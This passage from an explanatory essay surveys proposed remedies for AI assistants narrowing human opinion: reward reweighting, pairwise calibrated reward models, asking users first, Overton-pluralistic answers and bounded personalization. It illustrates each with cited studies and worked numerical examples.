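Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that no way of combining different people's preferences is neutral. She cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, but she acknowledges that the theorem doesn't apply directly to reward models. Even so, counting every vote equally is a choice that favours whichever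 group votes most.

Wang and colleagues use the model to make more text for the group that is losing ground. In their news loop, the left-leaning share of the article openings fell to 22 percent, or 1,100 of 5,000. By their formula, the model then writes seven continuations of each left-leaning opening, and the developer keeps the best two or three. Left-leaning openings end up supplying about 2,900 of the 5,000 training texts. Each continuation gets a score:

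$$R=1\times(\text{fluency, from 0 to 1})+3\times(\text{+1 if close to the original article, otherwise −1})$$

The second term stands in for political leaning, assuming that a continuation close to the original keeps its slant. On the news task, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this *reward-based reweighting* reduced the bias more than four alternatives did, including keeping all the old data and selecting the highest-scoring texts. On the task about factual and creative answers, it came second to keeping the old data. Wang and colleagues give only the ranking, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

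The method needs more computing but no new writers, so it costs little. But the score depends on what a human journalist wrote next. A developer who has that text could train on it directly, and chats have no human continuation to compare against. Wang and colleagues also warn that badly chosen rules could introduce new biases.

### Rewards that match the disagreement

Ordinary preference training fits one reward model to everybody's votes, and strong optimization then pushes the assistant toward the majority's answer. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) fit several reward models and give each a weight. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for any two answers, the total weight of the reward models that prefer the first equals the share of people who prefer it. If raters split 60–40 on road charges, two reward models with weights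 0.6 and 0.4 can match this split. The developer trains a separate assistant on each reward model, and however strongly it optimizes them, the mixture of assistants still reflects the split.

The number of reward models doesn't have to grow with the number of people. Picking *k* people at random and using their preferences gives an average squared error of at most 1/(4*k*), because that is the largest variance a sampled share can have. With 25 people, the typical error is at most 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove a bound of the same form, and also show that finding a perfectly calibrated set can be computationally intractable. In practice, they train one reward model, then train each new one on the disagreement the earlier ones missed.

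They tested this on four datasets with several ratings per comparison, three of them rated by humans, using reward models built from Llama 3 8B. Sets of two to four reward models matched the raters' split better than any single model that always sides with one answer could, and the gains levelled off at about six models. The test shows that a few models can represent disagreement, but the baseline was easy to beat, because a single model of that kind has a squared error of at least 0.16 on a 60–40 comparison.

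Nobody has used these rewards in a retraining loop. If raters keep their views, each round should reproduce the same 60–40 mixture and add no narrowing. But calibration cannot undo earlier narrowing. If earlier models have moved the raters from 60–40 to 70–30, these rewards will reproduce 70–30.

Rare views are poorly protected here too. Leaving out a view held by 3 percent of raters adds only about 0.0009 to the squared error, so a small set of reward models will probably not represent it. Halpern and colleagues also describe a way to remove outlying reward models as a safeguard against extreme ones, but it could also remove models that represent a sincere minority.

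Votes on pairs also leave out information that matters for narrowing. Suppose the three positions are full charges, charges with a rebate, and no charges, and raters split 50–50 on every pair. This could happen if half of them rank full charges first and no charges last, while the other half rank them in the reverse order, so the rebate is nobody's favourite. It could also happen if all six possible rankings are equally common, so the rebate is the favourite of a third of the raters. The effective number of favourites is 2 in the first case and 3 in the second. Halpern and colleagues point out that telling the two cases apart requires richer questions, such as asking people to pick the best of several answers.

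### Asking before showing

A developer can ask people for their own view before the assistant answers, and then train on that view. This keeps people from copying the answer on the screen and lets the training data include views the assistant never offered.

Asking people for their answer before showing them the model's removes the influence of that answer, but not of the model's earlier answers. In Glickman and Sharot's faces experiment, people's first answers drifted toward the classifier's even though they gave them before seeing its answer each time.

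Removing only part of the echo would still help. In the earlier illustration of human text that echoes a model, 17 percent of the model's starting error remained after five rounds. If asking first halved the echo, 8 percent would remain. The halving is a guess, and nobody seems to have measured the actual effect.

The method adds a question that many users would skip, and those who answered might not be typical. Stating a view could also make people hold to it more firmly, which would slow their drift toward the model's views but leave them less open to a good argument.

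### Several positions in one answer

An assistant could answer the question about road charges by setting out the main positions, as long as it doesn't always put the same one first. Researchers call this *Overton pluralism*, after the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers acceptable at a given time. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such an answer needs two scores. *Coverage* is the share of the views in a reference list that the answer includes. *Validity* is the share of the answer's positions that are on the list. If the list has five views and the assistant gives four positions, three from the list and one invented, coverage is 60 percent and validity is 75 percent. A model judged on coverage alone could score well by listing every position it can generate.

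*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to write answers that cover a range of reasonable positions. It first tunes a program that compares sentences by meaning, so the program can match the positions in an answer with those in the reference answer. It then uses the matches as rewards in reinforcement learning. The method reportedly works even on fairly small models, but the tests measure only the answers, not their effect on readers.

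Giving every position equal space would probably widen the range of opinion at first. In the first section's example, the public's five views have shares of 50, 25, 15, 7 and 3 percent. If those shares move a tenth of the way toward an answer that gives each view a fifth of the space, the effective number of opinions rises from 3.6 to 3.8. The rarest view grows from 3 to 4.7 percent, although nobody has made a better case for it. That might be acceptable on a question of values, but it would mislead people on a question of fact.

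The reference list of defensible views is the weak point. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* notes that the result depends on who proposed the views, who judged them defensible, and how the judges settled their disagreements. A view missing from the list gets no space in the model's answers, so an old list keeps opinion fixed much as an old archive does. Users can also undo the benefit by reposting only the paragraph they agree with, if the developer then trains on the reposts.

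### A model for each user

If a shared assistant pulls everyone toward the same answers, the developer could give each person an assistant that learns mainly from that person's feedback. Gârbacea argues that training on everyone's combined preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist. She cites performance gains of 15 to 30 percent on a benchmark of personalized tasks, but these don't show what happens to opinions.

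*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) analyses the effect on writing style. In its model, each writer has a fixed preferred style and settles at a mixture of that style and the assistant's. The weight on the assistant's style is the writer's *conformity*, *c*. A personal assistant learns partly from its own user, with weight ρ, and partly from the average of all users, with weight 1 − ρ. In the long run, the share of the original difference between two writers that remains is (1 − *c*)/(1 − *c*ρ).

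| Learning from the user's own writing | Difference kept, conformity 0.5 | Difference kept, conformity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None (one shared assistant) | 50 percent | 10 percent |
| Half | 67 percent | 18 percent |
| Nine tenths | 91 percent | 53 percent |
| All | 100 percent | 100 percent |

Personal assistants preserve differences, but when conformity is high, even a little shared learning removes many of them. Today's personalized assistants usually combine one shared model with notes about the user, so these assistants are probably closer to the top of the table than the bottom. Thejaswi and colleagues tested their theory only in simulations with synthetic data, and they studied style rather than opinion.

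Qiu and colleagues object that personalization replaces one large echo chamber with a small one for each user, and that lock-in can happen with any number of people. Their own threshold weakens this objection, because lock-in with one user is possible but takes far more trust. With 100 users sharing an assistant, trust of 0.11 in each direction was enough. With one user, the two trust values must multiply to more than 1, so either the person or the assistant has to treat the other's belief as more certain than its holder claims. This difference depends on the shared assistant adding up everyone's confidence. If it averages instead, the threshold is the same for any number of users, and personalization doesn't help.

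The stronger reply is that if a thousand people are each stuck in an echo chamber with a different view, the public's range of opinion hasn't narrowed. But a person whose assistant learns only from them loses the benefit of other people's evidence. When Törnberg and colleagues tuned copies of a model on feedback from opposing parties, the copies moved apart, so personalization could also replace narrowing with polarization.

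Accurate personalization may not keep people different from one another. *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (2025) simulated recommender systems, which choose what to show each user of a shop or a video site. More accurate recommendations narrowed each user's choices and made users more alike. Offering more items and categories, or using more information from people's social contacts, reduced both effects.

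To reduce the risk of filter bubbles, Gârbacea proposes *bounded personalization*, in which the assistant adapts to the user within limits that are the same for everyone. For political questions, a sensible limit would be to let the assistant adapt the length, tone and technical level of an answer, but not which arguments it includes. Halpern and colleagues suggest a compromise between one model and millions. They keep the number of reward models small, partly to avoid echo chambers, and users could choose among the few assistants trained on them.

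### Different answers, similar people

Most of these remedies keep the model's output varied, but its readers' opinions can still narrow. Suppose reference data keep an assistant's output at 60 percent in favour of road charges and 40 percent against, matching the public. At first, supporters place themselves at 100 on a scale of support and opponents at 0. Everybody reads the same mixture and moves a tenth of the way toward its average of 60 each round. After ten rounds, supporters are at 74 and opponents at 39.

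The average opinion is still 60, and the model still gives the same answers in the same proportions. A developer who checked only the model would miss that the distance between the two groups has shrunk by 65 percent. Adding more reference data would not help, because the model already matches the public perfectly. Developers therefore have to test a remedy on the people who use the model as well as on the model.
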